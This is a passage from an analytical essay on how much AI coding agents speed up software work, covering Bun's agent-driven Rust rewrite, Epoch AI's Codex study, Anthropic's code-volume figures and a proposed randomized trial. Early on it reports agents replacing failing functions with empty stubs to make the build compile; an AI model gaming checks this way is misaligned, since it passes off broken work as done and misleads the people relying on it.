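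Sumner, who created Bun, first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files. At the peak, 64 Claude agents ran at once. One agent translated a file, two checked the translation for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, agents told to make the program compile had replaced the failing functions with empty ones, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

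Bun's tests were the main way of evaluating the result. They are written in TypeScript, so they run unchanged on both versions, and they make over a million checks. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms. Few projects have tests that describe so completely what the program should do, which makes this an unusually suitable task for agents.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that these tests had missed the many bugs in the Zig version, so passing them can't establish that a million new lines, which no person has fully reviewed, are sound. The objection is partly right, since Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced. But the Rust compiler catches some memory errors that tests miss, except in the roughly 4% of the code where those checks are switched off, and the new version fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig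 release. Kelley created Zig, while Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model that did the rewrite.

For comparison, Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year without AI. Rewrites by hand often overrun because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how an estimate of nine months can turn into more than two years. But Sumner writes that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The estimated year of work is therefore a poor measure of the rewrite's value, and the same problem applies to estimates for other tasks that people take on only because AI has reduced the work involved.

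The 11 days end at the merge. Bun (2026) published the first stable release of the rewrite, version 1.4, 14 weeks later, on 20 August. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a promised date of 7 July and several later ones, all of which were missed. Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Lockwood also points out that the $165,000 seems to exclude the cost of the servers that ran the tests and of the work after the merge.

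The speed-up factor depends heavily on the end point. Three engineers for a year is 156 weeks of work, about 100 times Sumner's 11 days. If four people then spent all 14 weeks before the release on the rewrite, the total would be about 58 weeks and the factor 2.7. The real factor is probably higher, because the release also contained new features, but nobody has published the hours.

The rewrite produced working software. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by searching the installed program for the names of Rust files.

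### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI studied 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 into the public project for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make each change without AI, and used the median estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

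The share of these days with at least 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025 (only two of 101 days) to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. It was 0.7% and 1.0% in the last two quarters of 2025 and 5.1% in early 2026, so the growth is recent and steeper than it looks from the yearly comparison.

The estimates are rough. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three answers was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle answer is twice the true time, a "24-hour" day contains only 12 hours of work, which a person could do by hand. Epoch also divided each pull request's hours evenly among the dates of its commits. A developer who works on a change all week but commits it only on Friday would therefore seem to have done all the work on Friday.

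Nobody checked these estimates against human ones, and one of the three judges was an OpenAI model. OpenAI's engineers are not typical developers, since they were building the tool they were probably using. Epoch treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have written less code or different code. The study has no record of how long the engineers worked, so it can't give a speed-up factor.

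### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked out what the figure would imply for a researcher's total output, but others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

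Kwa starts with a formula in which output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

**Y = C^β × N^(1−β)**

Y is the value of the work, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of other work, such as planning and running experiments. All three start at 1. β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and C rises to 8 while N stays at 1, then Y rises to the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

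The result depends heavily on β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the middle of the answers people gave. If researchers spent 21% of their time coding, as developers did in one of the studies cited earlier, the same eightfold rise would give 8^0.21 = 1.55. Anthropic's staff may well have coded more than that, but a company's time records would be better evidence than survey answers.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, meaning that extra code can make up moderately well for a shortage of other work. Kwa finds that the gain changes surprisingly little with other values, from 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 2.91 at 2. With a low elasticity, people would write eight times as much code only if coding had become much faster, about 23 times as fast at 0.5. Coding would then take only 17% of their time, leaving the rest for other work.

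The simplified formula for Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data, which gave a much lower limit of a 26% gain, kept human effort fixed. If people moved all their coding time into the other half of the work, that half would double and the limit would rise to 2.52 times the old output. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how people use the hours they save. Kwa assumes that they use them in whatever way produces the most value, but acknowledges that they may instead write more code because it is fun.

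AI code may also be longer than necessary. In METR's first trial, developers who worked both with and without AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines with it, though the estimate is very uncertain. If that held at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model would give a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5.

Anthropic counted the lines of code itself, and it sells the tool that wrote most of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* notes that the figures are unaudited and were published days after the company filed to go public. In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that all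 their work really sped up fourfold.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. That pace also depends on computing power, so it differs from the gain in a researcher's output. By a formula that Kwa cites, a 2.5-fold gain in researchers' output would speed up research as a whole by a factor of about 1.7. That is within METR's range, but so are many other values. Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

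### A study that a team can run

The Itaú and Bun cases would be more convincing if they had been compared with similar work done without AI. A team can make this comparison on its own issues in a few months. The design below follows METR's trial but adds a blind review and a later check on the code.

1. List the issues before anyone knows which will allow AI. Keep the ones that developers refuse to include on a separate list.
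2. Have the developer who will do each issue estimate how long it would take by hand. Do this for the refused issues too.
3. Pair issues of similar size and let a coin decide which one in each pair allows AI. An issue stays in its group even if the developer never opens the assistant or gives up.
4. Log human time, including prompting, checking and answering reviewers. Record the time an agent works alone separately.
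5. Remove traces of AI from the pull request and have a colleague judge it without knowing the condition. The colleague notes the minutes spent and whether the code is fit to merge, then guesses whether AI was involved. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the review wasn't really blind.
6. After 90 days, add up the time people have spent repairing or undoing each change, and add it to the time in step 4.

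The study's precision depends on how widely times vary for reasons other than AI. Researchers measure this with the standard deviation of the logarithm of time, s. With 80 issues, 40 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in log time extends this far on either side of the estimate:

**1.96 × s × √(1/40 + 1/40)**

If s is 0.8, that is 0.35. When the true effect is zero and the estimate happens to be exactly right, the interval runs from e^−0.35 to e^0.35 times the time by hand, or 30% less to 42% more. Good estimates of each issue's length remove part of the variation and narrow it:

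| Quality of the developers' estimates | s | 95% interval around a zero effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 0.8 | 30% less to 42% more time |
| Correlation of 0.6 with actual time | 0.64 | 24% less to 32% more time |
| Correlation of 0.78 with actual time | 0.5 | 20% less to 24% more time |

The estimates in METR's first trial had a correlation of about 0.6, so a team should probably expect the middle row. Even in the best case, the interval around a measured time saving of 15% would run from 32% less time to 6% more. Narrowing the interval to about 10% either way would require about 420 issues with s at 0.5, and over 1,000 with s at 0.8.

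A team of ten can therefore detect whether an assistant saves a third of its time, but can hardly detect a saving of a tenth. The study is even worse at detecting a difference in fault rates. If eight of the 40 AI changes and four of the others need repairs, chance could easily explain the difference. It is still worth reading the faulty changes, because learning what the reviewers missed may help the team more than knowing the fault rate.

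If three developers do all 80 issues, the result describes those three, and a colleague who works differently may get another one.

### When nobody will work without AI

Some teams won't complete the third step. If developers refuse to do only some of the issues by hand, the team can randomise the rest. It can then use the estimates for the refused issues to calculate the largest saving the measurement could have missed by excluding them, as with the work missing from METR's second trial. Reporting that limit with the measured saving is more honest than reporting the saving alone.

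If developers refuse to do any tasks without AI, the team should stop trying to measure the benefit of AI over no AI. It has already decided to use AI, so the result would change little. It can instead randomize between two options it is still deciding on, such as a cheap model and an expensive one, as in METR's comparison of two models. It could also compare letting an agent finish a task alone with approving each step, or human review alone with AI review followed by human review. The steps and the precision stay the same.

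The team can't use such a study to show the finance department how much the subscriptions save. To measure that, it would still have to persuade a few developers to do a random selection of issues without the tool for a short time.
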